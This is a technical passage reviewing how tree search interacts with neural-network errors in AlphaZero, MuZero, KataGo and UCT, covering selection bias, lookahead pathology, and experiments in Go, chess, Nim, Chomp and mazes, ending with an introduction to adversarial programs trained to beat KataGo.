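A program that picks the move with the highest estimate tends to pick one that the network overrates. Suppose 20 moves are equally good and the network's errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the 20 estimates then exceeds the true value by 1.87 standard deviations on average, or about 0.09. The excess grows slowly with the number of moves, from 0.03 for two moves to 0.13 for 100.

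This bias does not harm the choice if all the moves are equally good. If one move is better than the other 19 by 0.05, the size of a typical error, it has the highest estimate only about 23% of the time. That is far better than the 5% from a random guess, but worse than a policy network that gives the best move a probability of 60%. So whether noisy estimates help depends partly on how good the policy already is.

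On the opponent's turn the bias has the opposite sign. The search takes the lowest estimate, because the opponent is expected to pick the move that is worst for the program, and the lowest of 20 estimates is on average 0.09 below the true value. In a search through both turns, the two biases only partly cancel. If the program has 20 moves, the opponent has 20 replies to each, and all 400 resulting positions are equally good, a minimax search underestimates the value of the root by about 0.05. The search first takes the minimum over each set of replies, and choosing the highest of these minimums makes up for only part of the underestimate.

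The sizes of the two biases also depend on how many plausible moves each side has. A line in which the program has many choices and the opponent has few tends to look too good. Because the bias differs from one line to another, it can affect which move the program chooses.

AlphaZero's averaging reduces the effect of errors in the value estimates, because the search visits a highly valued move more often and so evaluates more positions below it. The search visits an underrated move less often, so averaging does less to correct that error, which is why KataGo forces some visits in training.

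### Averaging and shared errors

Averaging removes errors only to the extent that they are independent. Suppose n estimates each have an error of standard deviation s, and any two of the errors have a correlation of r. The variance of their average is

(1/n²) · [n·s² + n(n − 1)·r·s²] = s² · [r + (1 − r)/n]

As n grows, the second part vanishes but the first remains. The standard deviation of the average therefore never falls below s·√r. For s = 0.2, it takes these values:

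| Estimates | r = 0 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 0.063 | 0.076 | 0.148 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.045 | 0.141 |

If the errors are independent, averaging 1,000 estimates reduces the variance from 0.04 to 0.00004. If the errors have a correlation of r = 0.5, the variance falls only to about 0.02, which is slightly lower than with ten such estimates and about the same as with two independent ones.

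High correlations are plausible in tree search, because one network evaluates every leaf and most leaves below a move share most of their stones.

However, a shared error does not affect the decision if it is the same for every move. Overestimating all moves by 0.4, for example, leaves their order unchanged. *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, 2018) describes an experiment by Sadikov and colleagues on the chess endgame of king and rook against king. Deeper search sometimes made the evaluations less accurate but the decisions better, because the evaluator's bias was similar across the positions at the edge of the search.

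For a choice between two moves, the error in the difference between their averages is what counts. Let r₁ be the correlation between errors below the same move and r₂ the correlation between errors below different moves. With n estimates for each move, the variance of the difference is

2s² · [r₁ − r₂ + (1 − r₁)/n]

For s = 0.2, n = 1,000 and r₁ = 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.006 if r₂ is 0.5 and 0.20 if r₂ is 0. Errors are therefore dangerous when they affect one move's whole subtree but not the alternatives. For example, the network may overrate every line that leaves a doomed group in place but correctly judge the lines in which the program saves it.

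More visits can correct such an error only by reaching positions where it disappears, for instance after the opponent has captured the group. The opponent's capturing moves must also have a high enough prior probability or estimated value for the search to follow them that far. Until then, more visits stabilize the average but don't make it more accurate.

### Search results as training targets

Errors in a search can also pass into the policy network, because AlphaZero trains it to imitate the search's visit shares. In the example above, a search with 1,000 visits gave the overrated move Y a share of 73%. If the policy network learned this target exactly, the next search with the same values and number of visits would give Y about 93%, so the wrong move would gain visits even though the value error had not grown.

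If the search never visits a move, the training target contains no new information about it, so the policy cannot learn from the search that the move is good. Danihelka and colleagues therefore train on a different target, which uses the search value for each visited move and an estimate of the position's overall value for unvisited moves. Their proof that this target improves the policy again requires correct values.

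The results of finished games counteract these effects. If Y is a losing move, the side that plays it will tend to lose in self-play, and training will lower the value network's estimate of the positions after Y. But this works only if the program, playing the other side, finds the moves that punish Y. If both sides overlook them, Y may win often enough in self-play that the results seem to confirm the estimate. In MuZero's Atari training, search errors also enter the value targets directly.

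More visits in training can therefore let one side find the punishing move, after which the game results correct the network. If neither side finds it, the extra visits strengthen the policy's preference for the wrong move. More visits in a match cannot change what the network has learned, because the network is fixed.

### Lookahead pathology in minimax search

In the early 1980s, Don Beal and Dana Nau independently found games in which a deeper minimax search consistently led to worse decisions. Researchers call this lookahead pathology. The finding was surprising because chess and draughts programs had almost always played better when they searched deeper.

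Zuckerman and colleagues show how it can arise in a one-move search. Every position is either won or lost, the player to move has two options, and the evaluator is wrong about any position with probability e, independently of the others. The program can either evaluate the current position directly, with error e, or look one move ahead and count the position as won if the evaluator rates at least one option a win. With e = 10%, the errors are as follows.

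| Options for the player to move | True result | Error without search | Error after one-move search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both win | Won | 10% | e² = 1% |
| One wins, one loses | Won | 10% | e(1 − e) = 9% |
| Both lose | Lost | 10% | 1 − (1 − e)² = 19% |

If both options win, the search fails only when the evaluator misclassifies both. If only one wins, the search fails when the evaluator misclassifies the winning option and classifies the losing one correctly. If both lose, a single error is enough to make the position look won. This is the same selection bias, with wins and losses in place of numbers. With 20 losing options instead of two, the search would misclassify the lost position 88% of the time.

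A deeper search repeats this step at every level, so whether errors grow depends on how often each kind of position occurs. *Minimax Pathology and Real Number Minimax Model* (2004) describes a basic model in which the error at the root approaches 50% as the depth increases.

The calculation assumes independent errors. If the evaluator always misjudged both options together, the error would be 10% in both positions, instead of 19% in the doubly lost position and 1% in the doubly won one. Shared errors prevent averaging from helping, but they limit the harm from choosing the maximum.

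### Why chess and draughts mostly escape it

*An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) reports the pathology in a game that Judea Pearl had invented for another purpose. Each square of a board randomly holds a 1 or a 0. The players take turns halving the board and discarding one half, one cutting vertically and the other horizontally, until one square remains. The player who made the last move wins if that square holds a 1. Nau's program evaluated an unfinished position by counting the squares with a 1, a sensible method that becomes much more accurate towards the end of the game.

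Nau calculated the probability of a correct decision in positions where one option won and the other lost. With up to seven moves left, deeper search generally helped. As games got longer, deeper search reduced accuracy more often, except when it came close to the end of the game. A search that reaches the end is always right, so only deeper searches that stopped short of it reduced accuracy.

In Pearl's game, the squares are independent, so two neighbouring positions may have unrelated results. Real games differ. In chess, for example, most moves leave most of the position unchanged. Nau also constructed a closely related game without the pathology. According to *Minimax Pathology and Real Number Minimax Model*, he showed that strong dependence between a position and its successors eliminates the pathology, and Beal, as well as Bratko and Gams, attributed minimax's success in real games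 to sibling positions having similar values.

Pearl proposed another explanation, based on traps. These are moves that end the game abruptly, which puts exact or nearly exact values into the tree at shallow depths. Similarly, *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology* reports a mathematical result that the pathology disappears if every position in the tree has a large enough chance of ending the game. Go has less of this protection than chess because a Go game normally ends only after two passes, while checkmate can occur early.

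Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, compared the proposed causes in simulated trees and real games. They measured pathology by dividing the share of correct decisions at one depth by the share at the next greater depth, so a ratio above 1 means that looking further ahead was harmful. It was more likely and more severe under three conditions:

- Each position has many possible moves.
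- Neighbouring positions have dissimilar true values, which they call low local similarity.
- The evaluator can return only a few distinct values.

In the chess endgames studied, deeper search helped overall but hurt in 5.5% to 9.2% of positions, an effect called pathology. A modified version of the African board game kalah showed consistent pathology when players had enough possible moves. Pathology also appeared in 19.7% of positions in the eight-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle for one player. *Pathology in Single Agent Search* (2005) mentions an earlier case in the same puzzle where the evaluator was a neural network, so pathology can also occur with learned estimates.

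Zuckerman and colleagues argue that every game that either player can win must contain some locally pathological positions. They changed minimax to track the probable error along with the value and to stop searching where the error would grow. In one setting of kalah, the modified version beat ordinary minimax at every depth they tested.

Go programs satisfy the first condition, because Go positions have many legal moves, but not the last, because the value network returns finely graded numbers. Local similarity varies with the position. A quiet move barely changes the likely result, but in a fight between large groups, one move can decide the game.

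### Lookahead pathology in Monte Carlo tree search

These results all concern minimax, which passes single leaf values up the tree. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) examines whether averaging leaf values prevents the problem. It studies UCT, the most common form of Monte Carlo tree search before AlphaZero. UCT has no policy network, so its exploration bonus depends only on visit counts. It plays the move with the highest mean value.

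Their artificial games have one main parameter, the critical rate γ. A player in a lost position has only losing moves. In a won position, one move is guaranteed to win, and each of the others loses with probability γ. A won position therefore has no losing moves at γ = 0 and exactly one winning move at γ = 1.

Nguyen and Ramanujan checked the model against a real game by using deep Stockfish searches to estimate the proportion of losing alternatives in chess positions. In about 40% to 50% of the sampled positions, more than 90% of the alternatives were losing. Later in the game, most positions had either very few losing alternatives or very many.

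They proved that for γ = 1 and a budget of N visits, UCT shows lookahead pathology if its exploration constant satisfies

c ≥ √(N³ / (2 log N))

This holds even if UCT receives the true value of every position. Such a large exploration constant makes UCT spread its visits evenly and search the tree level by level, so the averages below a winning move and a losing move become nearly equal. If each position has two moves and the program must choose between a winning and a losing one, the definition of the game determines the share of truly won positions, from the program's point of view, at each level below each move.

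| Levels below the move | Below the winning move | Below the losing move | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 50 points |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 25 points |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5 points |
| 4 | 37.5% | 31.3% | 6.3 points |
| 5 | 68.8% | 65.6% | 3.1 points |

The first visit to each move would show which one wins, but as the search goes deeper, it adds more and more positions with nearly equal averages, until it can no longer distinguish the moves. With b moves per position, the difference between the moves' averages shrinks by a factor of 1 − γ(1 − 1/b) per level. It therefore persists to greater depth in forgiving games, where γ is small and a mistake is less likely to lose.

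The error comes from averaging over moves that good players would never choose. AlphaZero also averages, but its policy and its changing values concentrate the visits on a few lines. With 1,000 visits, c would have to be about 8,500 to meet the theorem's condition, far above the 1.25 that AlphaZero uses in a somewhat different formula.

In experiments, pathology appeared at much lower exploration constants than the theorem requires. Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games for each combination of settings and gave UCT between 10 and 100,000 visits. They drew the value estimates from the distribution of Stockfish's evaluations in truly won and lost chess positions, but these finely graded estimates did not prevent the problem. At γ = 1, more search eventually reduced accuracy for every exploration constant and number of moves per position they tried. At γ = 0.9, this happened mostly with many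 moves per position and wide exploration, and at γ = 0.5 it almost never happened. UCT showed little or no pathology in Pearl's game, although memory limits restricted the test to small versions.

These results may not carry over to a neural network. The estimates in the experiments had independent errors, whereas a network's errors tend to recur in similar positions. The experiments also used no policy to guide the search. Nguyen and Ramanujan leave open whether UCT behaves this way in real applications, and they advise users to plot performance against the search budget before relying on UCT.

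Kocsis and Szepesvári proved in 2006 that UCT finds the best move if it can search without limit. Its visits eventually concentrate on the best lines, and it uses the true results of finished games. But the time needed can grow faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree, so the proof guarantees nothing for a search of practical length. It also does not apply to MuZero, whose search never uses true results.

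### What each theory predicts as visits increase

The predictions below are for a fixed network in play, except where the table mentions training.

| Theory | Condition | Expected effect of more visits |
|---|---|---|
| Policy improvement | The search values its candidate moves correctly | Decisions are at least as good as the policy's, provided that the search chooses its candidates suitably |
| Regularised policy optimisation | The difference between the moves' search values persists | The choice moves from the policy's favourite to the move with the highest search value, right or wrong |
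| Selection bias | Errors are independent | The bias is largest in small searches and shrinks as further visits test the high estimates |
| Shared errors | The network repeats a mistake throughout one move's subtree | Accuracy levels off early, and improves again if the search reaches positions where the mistake disappears |
| Search results as targets | Neither side punishes the mistake in self-play | More visits in training strengthen the policy's preference for the wrong move |
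| Lookahead pathology | Most alternatives lose, and the search explores widely | Accuracy falls after a certain budget |
| Convergence of UCT | The search can reach finished games and use their true results | The search eventually finds the best move, possibly after an impractical number of visits |

A program may win more games with 1,000 visits than with 100 and still play some positions worse, as minimax did in the chess endgames. To find such cases, an experimenter has to vary the number of visits on a chosen class of positions.

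If accuracy falls there, repeating the test with the true values in place of the network's estimates can help identify the cause. The decline should disappear if it came from value errors and remain if it came from averaging over bad moves.

An attacker who steers games towards one kind of position provides a similar test. If the victim's value network makes the same error across these positions, the attacker should keep winning over a wide range of visit counts and begin to lose once the victim searches deep enough to get past the error. If search amplifies errors, the attacker's win rate should rise as the victim searches more.

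## Experiments that vary search without an attacker

The simplest way to measure what search contributes is to keep a trained network fixed and change the number of visits. In ordinary games of Go, more visits make KataGo much stronger. In other settings, especially in positions unlike those in the training games, researchers have found smaller gains, no gains and, in a few cases, losses. A loss counts as search amplification only if value errors cause it. If search only fails to fix some mistakes, that is insufficient correction.

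In the solved games below, a position's true value is its result under perfect play. In the single-player tasks, the true value is the reward a given policy would actually earn.

### KataGo with and without search

Wang and colleagues estimated how much search adds to KataGo's strength in normal play. They had KataGo networks play each other at different visit counts and fitted Elo ratings to the results with a Bayesian method. KataGo was about 325 Elo points stronger than its network alone with 8 visits per move, and about 1,762 points stronger with 512 visits.

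A short match can confirm a lead of 325 Elo points, but a direct match could hardly measure a lead of 1,762, at which the stronger player loses about one game in 25,000. The larger estimate has to come from adding up smaller gaps between players of similar strength, which assumes that the gaps are additive, as the Elo formula implies. Between 8 and 512 visits, each doubling of the search added about 240 points on average. The total gain is similar to the 2,130 points between AlphaGo Zero with search and its network alone.

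These gains show that search corrects far more mistakes than it introduces in ordinary games, but they don't show that it helps in every position. The opponents were also KataGo networks, which may have the same blind spots and so fail to exploit them.

### Where search helps MuZero

MuZero uses search to choose moves during training, to produce the targets for its policy network, and to choose moves after training. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) measured these uses separately. They tested MuZero on eight tasks: the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a simplified Pacman called Minipacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9 by 9 board, and three tasks that involve controlling a simulated body. They scaled the scores so that an untrained policy gets 0% and the full MuZero gets 100%.

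| Use of search | Median score |
|---|---|
| One step of lookahead, for the policy targets only | 46.7% |
| Full search for the policy targets | 68.5% |
| Full search for choosing moves in training, one step for the targets | 66.7% |
| Full search for both | 90.3% |
| Full search for both, and for choosing moves after training | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search came from using it during training. After MuZero had trained with search, its policy network alone reached about 90% of the full score. Search after training was important mainly in Go and in Acrobot, where the program has to swing up a jointed pendulum. Deep search was often unnecessary. Looking only two steps ahead during training gave reasonable results even in Go and Sokoban.

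Hamrick and colleagues then gave the trained agents more search than they had used in training, in a test that left out Go. With the usual budgets of 10 to 50 visits, the agents scored 7.4 percentage points higher than with no search. With 625 visits, the median score was 4.7 points lower than at the usual budget. Scores improved slightly in Acrobot and Sokoban but fell in Minipacman.

More search was therefore harmful overall, but value errors were not necessarily the cause. Hamrick and colleagues suspected that errors in MuZero's learned model build up over long imagined sequences, so they replaced the model with the real game simulator. Scores then tended to rise with the number of visits in every task except Hero, although the typical gain over the usual budget was only about two points. Ms. Pacman's score more than doubled, but the simulator also gave the search access to information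 that a player does not have, such as when the ghosts will become dangerous again.

### When more search made MuZero worse

Amplification was clearest in these experiments when Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, which ignores the policy network, examines every move at one level before going deeper, and plays the move with the highest value. Performance collapsed with any amount of breadth-first search, even with the real simulator.

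Sokoban, for example, has five possible moves, so five visits are enough to evaluate each move once and pick the one with the highest value. Yet this agent did much worse than the policy network did without search. The simulator computed the positions correctly, so the value network was the only learned part of the decision. This is search amplification, although MuZero normally uses a different kind of search.

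Hamrick and colleagues attribute the collapse to a mismatch between the policy and value networks. The value network trains mostly on positions reached by the agent's usual moves. Moves with a low policy probability lead to positions that are rarer in the training data, where value errors are larger and selection bias is therefore stronger.

Suppose the move the policy network ranks highest is worth 0.6 and the value network estimates this correctly. The four other moves are each worth 0.3, but their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. At least one of the four will look better than the best move about half the time, whereas the policy network alone would always play the best move.

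MuZero's usual tree search showed a milder form of the problem in unfamiliar mazes. The researchers trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. With the learned model, scores rose very slightly up to 125 visits and then dropped sharply. With the real simulator, they rose further and began to fall only at 3,125 visits.

Hamrick and colleagues attribute that later fall to errors in the value and policy networks. An inaccurate model cannot explain it. The fall is probably another case of search amplification, but the experiment did not separate the effects of the two networks. It was smaller than the fall with breadth-first search because the policy network kept most visits on familiar moves.

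### What MuZero's learned model gets wrong

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) examines the other source of error, the model itself. The researchers trained 20 to 30 MuZero agents on each of three tasks: Lunar Lander, the Atari game Breakout, and Cart Pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. All three were deterministic and fully visible, so chance and hidden information could not have caused the errors.

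Their measure compares the rewards that a sequence of h actions really earns with the rewards that the model predicts:

error = | Σ γᵏ rₖ − Σ γᵏ r̂ₖ |

Here rₖ is the real reward at step k, r̂ₖ is the predicted reward, γ is the discount, and both sums run from k = 0 to h − 1. Cart Pole awards one point for every step the pole stays up. If the model predicts five points but the pole falls after three steps, the error is 2 before discounting. To evaluate a whole policy, He and colleagues averaged both sums over the action sequences the policy would produce and compared the averages. This measure does not use the value network.

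The first test used the policy that had collected the training data, which was MuZero playing with search. The model predicted the next few rewards with almost no error, but its errors grew as the sequence got longer, up to ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. So the model was not value equivalent to the real task, even for the policy it had learned from.

MuZero's learned model was less accurate for policies that differed from MuZero's own. He et al. took every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four in the other two tasks, and ranked them by how likely MuZero was to play them. In all three tasks, the model made larger errors on less likely sequences.

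They also saved each agent at several points in training and used the model from one point to evaluate the policy from another. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating the better policies the agents learned later. This limits what search can discover, because the model may predict a poor reward for a good policy. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because the sequences there were only five steps long.

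### How the policy network limits the damage

He and colleagues next tested how these errors affect planning. They replaced the value network's estimates in the search with random rollouts. They ran this search with either the learned model or the real one, and with either the policy network or equal probabilities for all actions.

Without the policy network, search in the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked somewhat, but much worse than the same search in the real model. When the policy network guided the search, search with enough visits did better than the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. In Breakout, more visits also helped, but search never did better than the policy alone.

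The policy network thus does more than save computation. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues compared the action sequences that the search simulated with and without the policy network. The guided search stayed closer to the policy's usual actions, and the model predicted the rewards of those sequences more accurately.

These planning failures come from errors in the model, which can misdirect a search much as value network errors do. They are not search amplification in the sense used here, because the experiment had removed the value network. With the value network in place, MuZero's normal search scored substantially higher than the policy network alone throughout training.

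That benefit looks larger than the one Hamrick and colleagues found for search after training. A possible explanation from He and colleagues is that the policy networks in the earlier study were already close to optimal, which would leave search little to improve.

### Nim and the limits of averaging

Solved games allow a stricter test, because an exact solver can check whether a move is a mistake. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained a program modelled on AlphaZero to play Nim, in which players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap and whoever takes the last counter wins. Nim is impartial, meaning both players have the same moves available in every position.

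The player to move loses against perfect play if, when the heap sizes are written in binary, every column has an even number of ones, and can win otherwise. Heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 are 0001, 0011, 0101, 0111 and 1001 in binary. The first column has one 1 and the last has five, so the player to move can win by removing the heap of 9, which leaves an even number of ones in every column.

The rule is easy to compute but hard for a neural network to learn from examples, because changing a single digit can reverse the result. If one heap is hidden, the others may give no information about who is winning, whereas a partly covered Go board usually still gives a good indication.

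Zhou and Riis found that their program played well on small boards and near the end of the game, where the search could examine every continuation. On larger boards, the policy network often gave no useful guidance and the value network did no better than random guessing. The program could handle only boards with fewer than ten heaps. Zhou and Riis would have expected it to handle 50 or more if the networks had learned the rule.

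Here, search does not sufficiently correct the value network's errors. If the network's estimates are no better than guesses, averaging more of them does not reveal the winner, and search helps only once it reaches finished games. The result alone does not show that extra visits make the chosen moves worse.

Zhou and Riis also distinguish two levels of skill. A champion gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, while an expert finds the best move in every legal position. Suppose a game starts with one heap of 2 and 100 heaps of 1. The first player wins by removing the heap of 2, because the opponent then faces an even number of single counters and every remaining move is in effect forced. A program can memorise this opening and become a champion without learning to count. With 57 heaps of 1 instead of 100, it would need to detect that the number is odd and take only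 one counter from the heap of 2.

### Chess positions that separate policy from value

Zhou and Riis also used Leela Chess Zero to analyse individual chess positions. For three of these positions, the table compares the policy network's top-ranked move with the winning move. Nodes are positions that the search examined.

| Position | Policy probability: favourite / winning move | Estimated chance of winning: favourite / winning move | Result of search |
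|---|---|---|---|
| Forced mate in two moves | 60.7% / 16.0% | 36.2% / 79.4% | Found the mate after 15 nodes |
| Pawn ending built to resemble Nim | 50.4% / 20.7% | 18.4% / 90.3% | Found the winning move after a few nodes |
| Forced mate in five moves | 35.9% / 16.5% | 64.5% / 63.5% | Had not found the mate after more than a million nodes |

In the mate in two and the pawn ending, the policy network was wrong but the value network ranked the moves correctly, so the search only had to try the winning move to find that it was better. In the mate in five, the value network also failed to distinguish the moves. The policy network gave the winning first move a substantial probability, so the search must have examined it and probably missed a necessary move later in the line. According to Zhou and Riis, traditional alpha-beta search would typically find such a mate almost at once.

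Search quickly corrected the policy's errors in two of the positions but did not solve the third. None of the three is evidence that search made the decision worse. Zhou and Riis selected or constructed these positions to illustrate weaknesses, so the positions can't be used to estimate how often such failures occur in normal games.

Search can also change the value estimate without changing the move. In another position, AlphaZero's estimate of White's winning chances varied between 65.7% and 74.1% as the search grew from 64 nodes to about four million. The same bishop move remained the best throughout, although the policy network had given it a probability of only 10.2%.

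### Connect Four and Chomp against exact solvers

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) compares an AlphaZero-style program with exact solvers, which the paper calls oracles, in Connect Four and Chomp. In Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns and try to get four in a row. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a rectangular board, along with every square below it and to its right. Whoever takes the top-left square loses.

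Kong and colleagues also trained a version with extra supervision. They added a term to the loss that rewards the policy network for giving high probabilities to the solver's best moves:

L = L_policy + L_value + λ · L_aux

The search procedure and the value targets stayed the same. The researchers checked the moves in 60 complete games for each version, and in 34 to 56 positions reached by random play.

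| Game | Version | Optimal moves in full games | Games without a mistake | Optimal moves in sampled positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Standard | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 58.9% |
| Connect Four | Extra supervision | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 76.8% |
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | Standard | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 50.0% |
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | Extra supervision | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 100% |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | Standard | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 40.0% |
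| Chomp, 10 by 11 | Extra supervision | 100% | 60 of 60 | 82.9% |

The Connect Four figures include mistakes that don't change the result. The solver ranks fast wins above slow ones and slow losses above fast ones, so a move that wins more slowly than necessary counts as a mistake. The Chomp comparison includes only winning positions, and every mistake there turns a won position into a lost one. On both rectangular Chomp boards, the standard program made such a mistake on the first move of every game.

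On square Chomp boards, by contrast, the standard program matched the solver on every winning turn in the sample games. The first player can win on these boards with a simple strategy of taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves two arms of equal length, and then copying each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. Rectangular boards with unequal sides have no such mirror strategy.

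With extra supervision, the program played the 10 by 11 board like a champion, perfectly from the start of the game, but it was not an expert, because it chose an optimal move in only 29 of 35 positions reached by random play.

Kong and colleagues tried another remedy on the rectangular Chomp boards, giving the network the last three positions instead of one. This did not help. The share of optimal moves in full games was 48.3% on the smaller board and 46.3% on the larger.

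### Wrong results as training labels

Kong and colleagues looked for the training problem described earlier, in which neither side in self-play punishes a mistake. They counted how often a side won from a position it would lose under perfect play. In Connect Four, this happened in 117 of 814 such positions, or 14.4%.

The wrong labels from such games cannot be the whole explanation. In standard Chomp they were rarer, at 3.1% and 4.3% of lost positions on the two boards, yet the program still played badly. On the 9 by 10 board, the version with extra supervision had a higher rate of wrong labels, 14.0%, and played much better.

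The extra supervision changed only the policy targets, so its success shows that better move suggestions can prevent many mistakes that search otherwise fails to correct. It may also have improved the value estimates indirectly, because the policy and value outputs share most of the network. Kong and colleagues evaluated the moves, not the value network's estimates, so their match rates don't measure the size of the value errors.

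The study shows that search left some mistakes uncorrected, but it does not test whether search amplifies mistakes, because it did not vary the search budget. Training was also short by AlphaZero's standards, with 7,000 self-play games for each Chomp agent and 14,000 for each Connect Four agent. Longer training or a larger search might have removed some of the mistakes.

### Learning values without tree search

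Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, measured errors of value and errors of play separately. They compared AlphaZero with a simpler method that does not use tree search in training. It still plays against itself, but its value network learns from the target

y(s) = max [ r(s,a) − γ · V(s′) ]

where the maximum is over all moves a, r is the result if the move ends the game and otherwise zero, and V(s′) is the network's value for the opponent in the next position. AlphaZero instead learns from the result of the whole game.

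The main tests used Connect Four and Hex on a 7 by 7 board, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. With an exact solver for each game, Boige and colleagues took three measurements:

- Value error is the average absolute difference between the network's estimate and the result under perfect play.
- Policy regret is the average amount that a chosen move loses compared with the best move. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0, a move that turns a win into a draw has a regret of 1.
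- The error rate is the share of complete games against the solver in which the program gets a worse result than the opening position allows.

Unlike value error, policy regret leaves out errors that do not change the choice of move.

Approximate value iteration produced more accurate values than AlphaZero in both games. Training with more visits per move made AlphaZero's values more accurate, but they were still less accurate at 512 visits. Part of the difference may arise because AlphaZero's value network learns to predict the results of self-play rather than those of perfect play.

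The simpler method also chose good moves with very little search. It evaluated each legal move once, which took at most 7 network evaluations in Connect Four and 49 in Hex, compared with 512 for the strongest AlphaZero version. In direct matches, it scored −0.09 in Connect Four and +0.38 in Hex, on a scale from −1 (losing every game) to +1 (winning every game).

### What better values add to the search

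Boige and colleagues then isolated the effect of value errors by keeping AlphaZero's policy network and search but replacing its value estimates with those from approximate value iteration. The error rate against the solver fell in both games at every visit count they tested. AlphaZero's search had therefore failed to correct some value errors that affected its results.

A further experiment tested minimax search in Connect Four without any policy network. Deeper search reduced the error rate with both sets of values, but the program with the more accurate values remained clearly stronger. Over the range tested, deeper search did not fully correct for errors in the values, and it showed no sign of amplifying them.

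In larger games, the simpler method needed more than one step of lookahead. Boige and colleagues compared it on Othello and 9 by 9 Go with MiniZero, an independent implementation of AlphaZero that searched with 200 visits per move. Without tree search, the simpler method was weaker than MiniZero. But in the same 200-visit search, MiniZero played both games better with the simpler method's value estimates than with its own. No practical exact solver exists for these games, so we cannot tell from the matches how far either program was from perfect play.

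The method's success is somewhat surprising because its training targets have selection bias. Boige and colleagues suggest that alternating turns keeps the resulting errors from accumulating, but they did not test this explanation.

### Mazes that change after training

Tamassia and Böhmer (2025) changed the task after training in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, whereas all the game experiments above kept the same rules. They trained AlphaZero-style agents to cross an 8 by 8 maze with two horizontal walls, each with a gap on the left or right. They then moved the gaps and tested the agents without retraining them.

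The search used the changed maze, so it correctly predicted where each move would lead, and only the network was out of date. In the hardest tests, both gaps had moved to the opposite side, making the old route useless. Standard AlphaZero performed poorly in these mazes, and even a relatively large search budget helped little.

The search keeps trying to go through the old gap because the network still gives a high value to the square in front of it. An agent that moves into a wall stays where it is and receives no penalty, so each failed attempt only delays the expected reward by one step, which multiplies its value by the discount of 0.95. If the square in front of the gap has a value of 0.8 and the best alternative has 0.5, the blocked path looks worse only after ten simulated bumps in a row.

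Ignoring the policy network helped in some mazes, but the misleading value estimates remained. Tamassia and Böhmer therefore changed the search in three ways. They removed the exploration bonus so that the search follows promising paths deeper, kept part of the search tree after each real move, and blocked imagined moves that return to a position already on the current path. With these changes, the agents found nearly optimal routes even with little search and no retraining.

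When the researchers left out only the blocking of repeated positions, the score in the hardest mazes fell close to zero at every search budget they tested. In one demonstration, an agent without this blocking searched 512 nodes, eight times as many as in training. Its search still stayed in front of the wall, whereas the search of the agent that blocked repetitions reached the goal many times.

Standard AlphaZero's scores in these mazes stayed low as the search grew, so the larger search did too little to correct the network's errors but did not amplify them. Tamassia and Böhmer expect that an arbitrarily large search would eventually overcome these errors. At practical search sizes, the result depended on whether the search used its extra visits to explore new positions or to revisit the ones where the network was wrong.

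## How adversaries were trained to beat superhuman Go programs

An attacker can steer a game towards positions that the value network misjudges, even if such positions almost never arise in ordinary play. Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. KataGo, the victim, did not change during the attack.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early. After the researchers blocked this trick, a second adversary learned to capture large ring-shaped groups of stones.

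### Exploitability and non-transitivity

Match results show how well a program plays against the opponents it happens to meet. Exploitability measures how badly it would do against the opponent best suited to beat it. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), Timbers, Bard and colleagues give a definition that, for a game like Go, comes to

exploitability = ½ · [u(b(π₂), π₂) + u(b(π₁), π₁)]

Here π₁ is the program's strategy as Black and π₂ its strategy as White. The best response b(π) is the strategy with the highest average result against π, and u is that average for the best responder, counting a win as +1 and a loss as −1. A perfect player has an exploitability of 0, because whatever the best responder gains on average with one colour, it loses with the other. The maximum is 1, for a program that the right opponent can always beat.

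Researchers have computed exploitability exactly for a form of two-player poker with about 10^14 decision points, but Go is far too large for this. Any opponent they find still gives a lower bound on a program's exploitability. If the opponent plays half its games with each colour and wins 95% overall, its average result is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, so the program's exploitability is at least 0.90. A failed attack proves much less, since a better one may exist.

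Someone could also beat KataGo by training a stronger Go program or searching deeper, but that would not reveal any particular weakness. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for non-transitivity, where A beats B and B beats C but C beats A. They found an adversary that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, even though KataGo beats professionals.

One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat the ring-capturing adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points. On a public Go server, the same adversary played more than 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level. It was at a disadvantage in these games because its search treated the human players as copies of KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its opponents would have helped much, since their adversaries often failed even against other versions of KataGo.

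### Why self-play seemed to offer protection

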